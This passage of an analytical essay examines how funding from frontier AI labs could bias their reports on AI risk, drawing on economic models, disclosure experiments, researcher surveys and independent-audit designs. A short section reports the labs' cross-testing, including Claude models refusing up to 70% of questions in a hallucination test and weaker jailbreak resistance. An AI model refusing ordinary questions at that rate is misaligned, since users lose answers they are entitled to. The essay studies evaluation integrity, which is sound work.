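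3. The report is therefore v + βx/c. Readers can't separate the two parts, so the uncertain part of the bias acts as noise with variance β²σx²/c². Their best estimate gives the report a weight equal to the share of its variance that comes from the true risk:

β = σv² / (σv² + β²σx²/c²)

The weight β appears on both sides of the equation because the sponsor and its readers respond to each other. The more readers rely on the report, the more reason the sponsor has to bias it, which gives readers a reason to rely on it less. Exactly one value of β between 0 and 1 is consistent with both responses. Readers subtract the average bias they expect, βμx/c, from the report before applying the weight.

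If readers know the stake, σx² is zero and β is 1, so they can calculate the bias exactly and subtract it. If x and c are both 1, for example, the bias is 1, and a report of 1 means the true risk is 0. The sponsor misleads nobody but still has to bias its reports, because readers would subtract 1 from an honest report too. Jiang points out that the sponsor would be better off if it were unable to misreport.

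If readers don't know the stake and its average is zero, they have no reason to adjust the report up or down, but they should give it less weight. If σv = 1, c = 1 and σx = 2, then β is 0.5, since 1/(1 + 0.25 × 4) = 0.5. A report one unit above readers' prior guess then raises their estimate by half a unit. They would respond the same way to an honest study with a measurement error as large as their own uncertainty about the risk.

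When the average stake is 1, the sponsor probably gains from alarm but might gain from reassurance, and readers expect a bias of 0.5. A report one unit above their prior guess moves their estimate up by only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. A report one unit below it moves their estimate down by 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, three times as far. The difference is the extra weight readers give to a finding against the sponsor's interest, and it disappears when the average stake is zero.

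Giving a report less weight means staying closer to what one already believed. If an alarmed reader and a calm one read the same report from a lab whose preferred conclusion is unknown, both should stay fairly close to their original views. Such research therefore does less to settle disputes about AI risk than equally careful work whose sponsor's preference is known.

In the original model, as Nguyen explains in *Reporting Bias* (2015), the manager sees only a noisy measurement of the truth, which adds the variance of the measurement error to the denominator and lowers β further. Nguyen also notes that greater uncertainty about the stake makes the average correction smaller. In the example above, readers subtract 0.5 from the report when they are unsure of the stake, and 1 when they know it equals 1. A reader who applied the full correction for a known stake and also cut the report's weight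 would overcorrect.

Jiang shows that the ability to bias reports benefits the sponsor on average only if readers' uncertainty about the sponsor's stake is large compared with the stake's average (σx² > μx²). In the example, σx² is 4 and μx² is 1, so the sponsor gains. A lab that could influence its research would then have a reason to keep outsiders uncertain about what it wants.

Stronger deterrents to bias help readers whichever way the sponsor leans. If c doubles from 1 to 2 in the example, β rises from 0.5 to about 0.68. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) qualifies this by studying penalties for statements that depart from an official language too crude to express everything the speaker knows. When the audience knows the speaker's stake, heavier penalties reduce bias but also make reports less informative, because speakers stick to the official wording even where it misleads.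 When the audience doesn't know the stake, heavier penalties also remove some of the noise that this uncertainty adds, and communication can improve. If a lab had to describe every model as "safe" or "unsafe", penalties for using the wrong word could have both effects.

### Why more studies from one lab may not help

Running more studies is the usual remedy for noise because chance errors tend to cancel, but it does not remove a bias that all the studies share.

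Suppose half of all sponsors leave their studies alone, a quarter make every study report "high", and a quarter make every study report "low". Honest studies are right 80% of the time, as before. One "high" report then favors "high" being correct by 1.86 to 1. If a sponsor funds two studies and both report "high", the ratio rises to about 2.1 to 1. If it funds ten and all report "high", the ratio is only about 1.2 to 1, which is weaker evidence than one report provides. Ten honest studies would all reach the right answer only about 11% of the time, so unanimous results probably mean that the sponsor dictated them. Ten "high" reports from ten sponsors with unrelated stakes would together favor "high" by about 490 to 1.

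Real sponsors rarely dictate everything, and a milder shared bias would not make agreement between studies count against a finding, but it would limit what agreement can prove. In the Fischer and Verrecchia example, the bias and the true risk each have a variance of 1, and the sponsor already knows the truth. Ten of its reports would therefore contain the same bias and give the same number, and readers should move only halfway towards that number, as they would after one report. If the sponsor's studies also had chance errors, averaging the results would remove most of those errors but none of the bias.

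If ten sponsors had unrelated stakes, the variance of their average bias would fall to 0.1, and readers could give the average report a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. This calculation assumes each sponsor adds as much bias as it would alone, though each would have less reason to because its report would be only one of ten.

Frontier labs' stakes are related, because a scandal or a new law can affect them all. If the correlation between any two sponsors' stakes were 0.5, the average bias of ten sponsors would have a variance of 0.55, and the weight would be about 0.65. More sponsors of the same kind could never raise it above two-thirds. A study funded by a different kind of organization, such as a university or a charity, would therefore add more than another lab's study of equal quality, unless that organization depended on the labs.

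Counting papers is misleading for the same reason. A lab may publish five papers on one model that share a test environment, a grading method and a manager who decides when the work is finished. A choice that biases one of these papers may bias the others, so a reader who treated them as independent findings would be far too confident.

### A test with executives' pay

The Fischer and Verrecchia model has been tested on company earnings reports, the setting it was written for, but not on AI labs. A manager whose bonus is tied to profit may want reported earnings to look high, while one who expects a grant of stock options may want them to look low, to keep the share price down until the grant is made. If investors learn more about managers' pay, they should be better able to allow for such motives, and share prices should respond more strongly to earnings reports.

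Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, tested this using a change in disclosure rules. In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to explain their executives' pay in much more detail, including performance targets and the timing of option grants. The rules covered financial years ending on or after December 15, 2006. Companies whose year ended in December had to comply almost at once, while those whose year ended in September, October or November had most of another year before they had to. The study compared the two groups before and after the change, using 14,509 quarterly observations from 2,765 companies.

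They measured how far a company's share price moved in the three days around an earnings announcement for a given surprise in earnings. This earnings response coefficient corresponds to β. It rose by 0.925 more at the companies already under the new rules than at the later companies, which they reweighted to resemble the earlier ones. The difference is about 20% of the earlier companies' starting level of 4.57, and chance alone would produce one so large about 1% of the time. Without the reweighting, the estimate was 0.648 and the evidence was weaker.

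The direction of the result fits the model, but most of the 20% effect comes from a fall in the coefficient at the comparison companies, from 5.74 to 4.92. At the companies under the new rules, it rose only slightly, from 4.57 to 4.67. The estimate therefore assumes that the coefficient would have fallen equally at the disclosing companies without the rules. Ferri and colleagues found no such divergence between the groups in the previous year, which supports the assumption, but the comparison companies supplied only 12% of the observations.

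Other details also fit. The effect appeared only at profitable companies, perhaps because loss-making ones rely less on formulas to set managers' pay. Among the companies under the new rules, the response rose more at those that had not received a letter from the regulator criticising their disclosures. But better disclosure might also have deterred managers from biasing their reports, which would also raise β. The test is reasonable evidence that people can use information about a reporter's motives. It doesn't show how much a lab's disclosures would help, because professional investors study earnings reports every quarter and soon learn how the company did.

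### When telling readers about the stake backfires

Economic theory gives only qualified support to the idea that a report becomes more useful when the lab reveals what it would gain from each result. Whether this disclosure helps depends on whether readers can check what the lab tells them.

In *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (2008), Li and Madarasz study an informed adviser who can say anything without penalty. They find that forcing the adviser to reveal a bias can leave both the adviser and the listener worse off, including when some advisers lean one way and some the other. When nobody can verify a message, listeners believe only vague statements from an adviser whose interests differ from theirs, and hiding the bias can keep more precise statements believable. In the simplest case, the result assumes that the adviser knows the truth perfectly and isn't too strongly biased, as Li and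 Liu note in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022).

An executive's speech about the distant future resembles that kind of advice, but a published test result usually doesn't. A lab can withhold a result or describe it vaguely, but inventing one is risky if outsiders might repeat the test. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) considers an expert who is allowed to withhold information but not to lie, and reaches a conclusion much more favourable to disclosure.

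Suppose a lab announces only that the chance of some accident is between 2% and 10%. If readers know that the lab wants to seem safe, they will assume the figure is 10%, because a lab with a lower figure would have published it. Labs with lower figures therefore publish them, and readers learn the truth. If readers don't know which way the lab leans, the announcement could come from a lab that knows the figure is 10% or from one that knows it is 2%, and readers who settle on 6% will believe what either lab wanted them to.

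Mezzetti shows that some experts always get their ideal outcome when the direction of their bias is uncertain, and that experts would choose to keep it uncertain. Decision makers need to know only the direction of the bias, not its size. One of his examples is a biotechnology company, which may want to publish early research to attract investors or withhold it from competitors. A frontier lab has both motives too.

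Silence is harder to interpret than a vague answer, because a lab that has published nothing about a danger may not have studied it. Li and Liu add this possibility to a model in which experts can't lie. Someone who knows that a lab wants to seem safe will treat its silence as a bad sign, which is a damaging mistake if the lab has no result. Someone who doesn't know the lab's preference will interpret the silence more neutrally. Li and Liu find that revealing the bias is harmful when the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to know the answer, and helpful otherwise. Revealing a lab's bias should therefore help most with dangers that the lab has certainly tested for.

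All these models assume that people reason correctly about motives, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, the experiment had 147 participants and six jars, worth $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. Some students whose advisers had a conflict of interest were told in large, bold type that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

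| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. The estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, while the advice had risen by $4, so their errors grew even though they had been told which way the advice leaned. However, people tended to undervalue the jars, so some exaggeration brought their estimates closer to the truth, and estimators whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict did no worse than those with honest advisers.

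A later experiment with 261 people dealt with this problem by using the sale prices of four houses, which participants judged more accurately. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average when they did not have to disclose their incentives, and $255,394 when they did. Again, the people they advised earned less when the incentives were disclosed (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

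Loewenstein and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that it is acceptable to mislead people who have been warned. In follow-up studies, some advisers did exaggerate for the first reason, but a smaller group became more restrained because they feared they would lose all their influence if their bias was obvious. The evidence for the second explanation was stronger, since participants judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

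Some findings from this research probably don't apply to lab reports. In one experiment, 52% of people who received bad advice followed it when they did not know of the adviser's conflict of interest, and 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. The people told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about seeming to accuse the adviser of corruption. The effect was much weaker when the disclosure came privately from someone else. A legislator reading a technical report at home has little reason to feel that pressure, although an official who deals with a lab's staff every week might feel it.

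An unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore comes closest to testing the effect of an unknown direction of bias. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Different groups read that the source wanted a high answer, that it wanted a low one, that it may have wanted them to answer "one way or another", or that the number was random. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference, though the groups were so small that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The "one way or another" warning, which showed no sign of helping, was about as informative as the usual note that a study's authors work for an AI company.

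People need some idea of how a motive changes advice before they can correct for it. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that those who have no such idea may ignore a disclosed conflict of interest. In their research, readers made good use of a disclosure only when they saw a second opinion at the same time, each source's incentives were stated, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A lab's report would often fail the last condition, because readers who don't know which conclusion the lab prefers have trouble recognising bias.

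### Where the models fit labs badly

The formula for β depends on the spread of the lab's possible stakes and on how much the lab would lose by biasing a result. Nobody has measured either quantity for a frontier lab, so the weight of 0.5 illustrates the reasoning and is not an estimate. Both quantities would also differ between claims. The case for cutting the weight of every finding equally is strongest for claims about the danger of AI in general, where the labs' preference is least clear.

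Fischer and Verrecchia also assume that the stake is unrelated to the truth. But a lab may want reassurance most when its model is dangerous, because it then has the most to lose. In the first example, suppose the lab dictates a "low" result in half its studies when the risk is high, but doesn't interfere when the risk is low. Out of 100 studies, 40 report "high" when the risk is high, and 20 do so by mistake when it is low. A "high" report then favors high risk by only 2 to 1, down from 4 to 1, even though readers know which finding the lab prefers. An alarming result from a lab that prefers reassuring ones is therefore good evidence only if the lab's interference doesn't depend on the true level of risk.

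In the model, the sponsor also has a single stake, although people inside a lab may want different results. One could treat their combined influence as one uncertain bias, but it would not respond to readers as it does in the model. An executive who wants a product launch, for example, may care little whether the public believes the accompanying paper.

The model's largest gap concerns intention, because it assumes that the sponsor knows the truth, calculates the best distortion and pays for it. Cain argues that most people think of conflicts of interest this way, as deliberate corruption, while research suggests that the bias is more often unconscious. A researcher who hopes an AI model is safe may stop looking for faults slightly too soon, and a colleague who fears it may keep testing until something goes wrong. Neither has chosen a value of b, so both could truthfully deny trying to mislead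 anyone.

Whether or not the researchers are sincere, if the direction of a bias is unknown and its average is zero, the report deserves a weight of σv²/(σv² + σb²), where σb² is the variance of the bias. But sincerity weakens some remedies. Penalties for lying do little to restrain people who believe what they write, and researchers can't disclose a leaning they haven't noticed. A calculating sponsor also adds less bias when readers rely less on its reports, whereas a researcher's hopes and fears may affect the work just as much when nobody outside the lab believes it.

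## Ways to find out which direction the bias runs

Researchers could in principle measure which way a lab's bias tends to run, and some evidence already exists. Much of it compares the views of people who have a stake in a lab with those of people who don't, or one person's views at different times. These comparisons cover opinions more than studies, so they are mostly relevant to whether AI in general is dangerous, the question on which the labs' preference is hardest to guess.

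### Researchers inside and outside the labs

If a stake in a lab made people exaggerate the danger, lab employees should estimate it to be higher than other researchers do. Alexander argues that they don't. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

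*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous edition of the survey, which asked nearly the same questions in October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of six leading venues, and offered each $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

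| What the question asked | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. People evidently aren't sure of these numbers, so a small gap between two groups of respondents would mean little.

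The survey compared respondents in industry with those in academia, and both groups gave a median chance of 5% to extinction. Respondents in industry were slightly more optimistic on a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. They gave a median chance of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics, and both groups gave 5% to an extremely bad one.

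However, "industry" covers far more than the frontier labs, and no published survey of researchers seems to report the labs' employees separately. The survey therefore doesn't show whether a stake in a lab raises or lowers a person's estimate. It does show that alarm is common among people with no stake in a lab, which is good evidence against the claim that the labs invented it.

The outsiders' answers may have biases too. Open Philanthropy, a charity that has paid for a great deal of AI safety work, funded the 2023 survey, and a high-risk finding would help to justify its grants. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. She has a better defence in the data. Worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about AI, but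 the respondents who had hardly thought about its social effects also gave a median of 5%. Those who had thought about them a lot gave 9%. (Another table in the paper has a much wider gap between these groups, but it contradicts the medians reported elsewhere in the paper.)

Who turns up can matter enormously. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard.

 

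*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event, about three times the mean in Grace's survey. It lists self-selection as a likely reason for the difference, along with changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

Outsiders and lab employees may also know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. If lab employees have had more exposure, their risk estimates could differ from outsiders' for that reason alone.

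### How hiring can hide a bias

People who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to join a lab, and they may also be more worried about it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 researchers expect powerful AI soon and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, while the other 500 don't and put it at 4%. The labs hire 80 from the first group and 20 from the second. The average estimate is then 16.8% inside the labs and about 11.5% outside, even though working at a lab has changed nobody's estimate.

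Now suppose that working at a lab lowers every employee's estimate by a third. The average inside the labs falls to 11.2%, almost the same as outside. A survey would find no difference between the groups, even though the labs had a large effect on what their employees believed.

Selection can also work the other way, because some people who think AI is very dangerous refuse to work for a lab. Equal medians are therefore compatible with a bias in either direction. They are evidence only against the simplest version of the hype argument, in which lab employees are worried and independent experts are not.

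### What Amodei said before he had a company

Comparing a person's views before and after they acquired a stake avoids some of this trouble. Alexander gives a good example in Dario Amodei, who debated the dangers of superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before he worked in technology and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

In July 2017, Amodei, who worked mainly on safety at OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate as their number grew, and that he feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how the coalition would help the company beat its competitors.

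The 2013 debate is strong evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests did not create Amodei's fears. The 2017 interview is weaker evidence about the fears, because he already worked for a lab, but it shows that he also wanted coordination long before Anthropic existed. Brockman's reaction, if Hedley remembers it correctly, suggests that at least one executive saw no profit in the idea.

A stake could still have changed how worried Amodei is, or what he emphasises. Detecting that would require comparable probability estimates from before and after he had the stake, and the 2017 remarks that Alexander quotes contain none. Sincere early concern also doesn't rule out selection by the market. Many people had opinions about AI in 2013. If investors and engineers later preferred founders who took the danger seriously, the industry would have ended up with alarmed leaders without anyone changing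 their views.

One leader is a small sample. Sam Altman also warned about superhuman AI before OpenAI had anything to sell, and he signed a letter about extinction risk in May 2023, but he sounded much calmer in 2025 and alarmed again in 2026. His record is about as consistent with responding to OpenAI's interests as with responding to the evidence.

### People who gave up money to leave

A person who gives up shares in a lab to criticise it is speaking against their own financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he left Anthropic.

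SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was not promoting his own speciality when he complained that the companies neglected safety.

Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Hinton had just quit Google, so he fits better among the people who left than among the experts with no tie to a major AI company, where Alexander puts him. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. His view is the opposite of what one would expect if a stake in AI made people talk up the danger, but he is only one person.

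These departures are good evidence of sincerity but poor evidence of what the average lab employee believes, because the most worried people have the most reason to leave. The press also has little interest in an engineer who dismisses the fears and moves to a start-up. Some of those who leave also acquire a new stake in the debate. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start one that works on making AI safe. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

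Comparing these people with employees who stayed helps a little. *Pacing the Frontier*, the joint letter of July 2026, had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. It warned of a real risk that AI would advance beyond human understanding or control. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance of human extinction and calls that "ridiculously high".

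So some people who stayed are seriously worried too. But signing a letter alongside one's bosses is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, and the number of signatures doesn't show what proportion of employees agreed. If the people who left and the people who stayed have similar fears, a continuing salary probably isn't what sustains those fears. The salary might still make employees more willing to believe that their own lab can manage the danger, which is where Coxon disagreed with Anthropic.

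### Forecasts that have come due

Lab leaders and outside experts clearly disagreed about the speed of AI progress, and events have begun to show who was closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of its experts' forecasts predicted much slower progress than lab leaders' statements about the approach of superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

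*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In mathematics, for instance, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. For the most part, only company leaders expected too much, and Todd thinks they erred only slightly. He says a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That error is small for someone planning a decade ahead, but a customer who bought a product on a six-month promise might wait 18 months.

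Todd had a stake in this verdict because people had accused him of believing the chief executives' hype. But he is open about his own misses, such as his prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests. It missed by a lot only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than the median forecast.

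If leaders exaggerate what AI can do in order to impress investors, their forecasts should be too high, and they were. But the error was small, and it may have arisen without exaggeration because people who expect fast progress are more likely to start AI companies. Leaders have also seen unreleased models and partly control when they come out, which should make their forecasts more accurate and could therefore hide a larger bias.

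The record bears on risk because many warnings start from a claim about capability, and critics can no longer easily dismiss those warnings by saying that lab leaders always wildly overstate what their technology will do. Todd's scoring also weakens the case for judging the labs against the surveys. In the same 2024 survey that Alexander cites, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, until about 2054. A group whose capability forecast now looks almost three decades too late may also be wrong about risk, in either direction.

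Leaders with a good record of forecasting capability may still be wrong about danger, which also depends on what AI systems try to do and how well people defend against them. Estimates of catastrophe are also much harder to score. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 at 25% and another at 5%. If none happens by then, the evidence favours the lower estimate by only 0.95 to 0.75, or about 1.27 to 1.

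Predictions of smaller, dated events would be more useful. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet by September 2027, but since he said only that it could happen, he would not be proved wrong if it didn't. A probability for a clearly defined attack would have been easier to check.

### Labs that test each other's models

It is easier to guess which result a lab wants when it tests a competitor's model. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's public models, after each had relaxed some safeguards for the other. The exercise resembled the antipsychotic trials, where the sponsor's drug nearly always won.

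The labs' results were less one-sided. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own models. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. But the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

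Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI praised Claude's obedience to developers. Both findings went against the interest of the lab that reported them, which suggests that rivalry did not dictate the results. However, each lab had a reason to be polite, because it knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. Little money depended on the outcome, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared. Each lab also chose its own tests, so its own models may have had an advantage if the lab had used similar tests while developing them.

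A better exercise would have both labs run the same tests on both labs' models. Suppose they score safety from 0 to 100. Anthropic gives its own model 80 and OpenAI's 75, while OpenAI gives Anthropic's model 70 and its own 77. Anthropic's model is 5 points ahead in Anthropic's tests and 7 points behind in OpenAI's. The models are the same, so the 12-point disagreement must come from the testers or from chance. If it isn't chance, the labs favour their own models by an average of 6 points.

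This method can't detect a bias that the labs share. If both labs wanted AI to look safe and added 10 points to every score, the disagreement would still be 12 points. Detecting a shared bias requires a tester from outside the industry.

### A study that would measure the effect

No published study seems to have tested whether money from a frontier lab predicts what researchers conclude about AI risk. The closest work counts ties to industry but doesn't look at conclusions. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing and automatically labelled each author's affiliations, using a list of company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd".

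Bosten and Kleinberg found that at least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from industry, so most of these ties were collaborations with academics. Counting affiliations is easy and repeatable, but it misses grants, free computing power, shares and past jobs. The field's main association did not require authors to declare such interests at its conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, but do not claim that the ties caused bias.

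The Cochrane reviewers coded findings as favourable or unfavourable to the sponsor. Researchers studying AI risk could instead record whether each finding makes AI look more or less dangerous, and see which way the lab-funded findings differ from the rest. They would then not have to assume the direction of bias in advance.

The sample could include every public paper and technical report since 2023 that tests a frontier model for danger or estimates the danger of AI in general. If half of the independent findings were alarming, the researchers would need about 210 findings from each group for each type of claim to detect an effect as large as the Cochrane ratio of 1.27. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Labs publish few papers on dangerous capabilities, so the study would also have to include the reports they release with new models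 and count each danger tested as a separate finding. Findings from the same report are related, so the study would then need a larger sample.

As in the antipsychotic study, someone would first remove the names of authors, companies and products. Two coders, without knowing who had paid for the research, would then sort each finding by the type of claim it makes and rate how dangerous it makes AI look. They would also guess the funder, and if they were often right, the blinding would have failed. Language models could do this work cheaply, but they are the labs' own products and might be able to identify the papers.

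The comparison group should be findings about the same models and dangers by people who have taken no money from a lab, own no shares in one and haven't recently worked for one. Universities, government institutes and charities that worry about AI should count separately, because they may have preferred findings of their own. The researchers making the comparison would also have to record how much access each team had, since a lab can run tests on its own model that outsiders can't.

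The table gives the predictions of five hypotheses. "Higher" means that lab-funded studies report more danger than independent ones, or more capability in the second column.

| Hypothesis | AI in general | Own model's capability | Own model with safeguards | Rivals' and open-weight models | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding has no effect | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Labs use danger as advertising | Higher | Higher | Same | Same | Same |
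| Labs want rules that burden rivals | Higher | Same | Lower | Higher | Same |
| Labs want to sell without interference | Lower | Lower for skills such as hacking | Lower | Same | Lower |
| Worried people join labs | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Same |

The first column alone can't distinguish between three hypotheses, because they predict the same result there. Findings about the labs' own safeguards are more useful. These should be more alarming than outsiders' findings if labs employ unusually worried people and leave them alone, and more reassuring if labs want to keep out competitors or launch quickly.

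Comparing authors' work before and after they moved into a lab during the period would help to separate hiring from influence. If their findings were already alarming before the move and stayed the same afterwards, the lab hired people who were already worried rather than making them worried. The study should also compare the labs with each other. If one lab's interests favour alarm and another's favour reassurance, the average of their findings could match the independent average, but the findings would differ more from lab to lab than chance would explain.

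The study could even detect some effects of secrecy. If a lab withheld its alarming results, its published findings would be less alarming than outsiders' findings on the same models. But if a lab avoided a subject altogether, and outsiders lacked the access to test it, there would be nothing to compare.

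## Keeping the lab from choosing, paying and silencing its evaluators

Until someone measures which way lab money pushes findings about AI risk, safeguards have to work without that knowledge, and some can. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its claims about risk. A lab that picks and pays its evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and approves the final text can get whichever result it wants, alarming or reassuring. A firewall is an arrangement that keeps a sponsor from influencing how a study is designed, run, interpreted or published. It is direction-neutral if it works whichever finding the sponsor prefers.

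### How control distorts results in either direction

Suppose ten equally competent evaluators would estimate the chance of some accident at 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, for an average of 5.5%. A lab that knows their leanings can hire the one who would say 1% to look safe, or the one who would say 10% to look powerful, and neither evaluator has to be dishonest. If the lab has to accept an evaluator drawn by lot, the estimate could still be far from 5.5%, but the lab can't choose whether it is too high or too low.

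Controlling which reports are published has a similar effect. If the lab hires three of the ten evaluators at random and publishes only the report it likes best, the published figure will average 2.75% when the lab wants reassurance and 8.25% when it wants alarm. Publishing all three reports brings the average back to 5.5%.

Access matters because an evaluator can judge only what the lab provides. A model without its safeguards will look more dangerous than the version customers use, and a lab could supply either. Payment influences evaluators more slowly, because they hope for another contract. A contractor who talks to the lab every week can probably guess which conclusion it wants, even if the public finds that hard.

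Removing these controls does not help with a mistake that all ten evaluators share, such as reliance on the same flawed test.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such changes work comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme there has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

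The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that some auditors did not take them. The scheme's rules had seemed strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate if its reports were inaccurate.

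Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. Half the factories in each region, chosen at random, came under a new system with four parts:

1. The factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
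2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings at the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the start of the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy, as measured by those repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low ones would have. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

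The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues presume that the factories cleaned up because they knew the regulator would now receive more reliable reports.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Everyone involved in the Gujarat experiment also knew that the factories wanted low readings, so it did not test what happens when the preferred finding is unknown. But none of the four parts depends on knowing the preferred finding. An assigned auditor on a flat fee gains nothing from pleasing the factory, whatever the factory wants, and a repeat reading would expose a figure that is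 too high as easily as one that is too low.

### What a pooled fund could copy

No American regulator can force a frontier lab to accept an assigned evaluator, but a fund that collected money from several sources and hired evaluators itself could copy part of the Gujarat system.

| Part of the system | What a fund could do alone | What would need a regulator or the lab's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Draw evaluators by lot from a qualified list | Making a lab admit the evaluator drawn |
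| Flat fee from a central pool | All of it | Making labs contribute |
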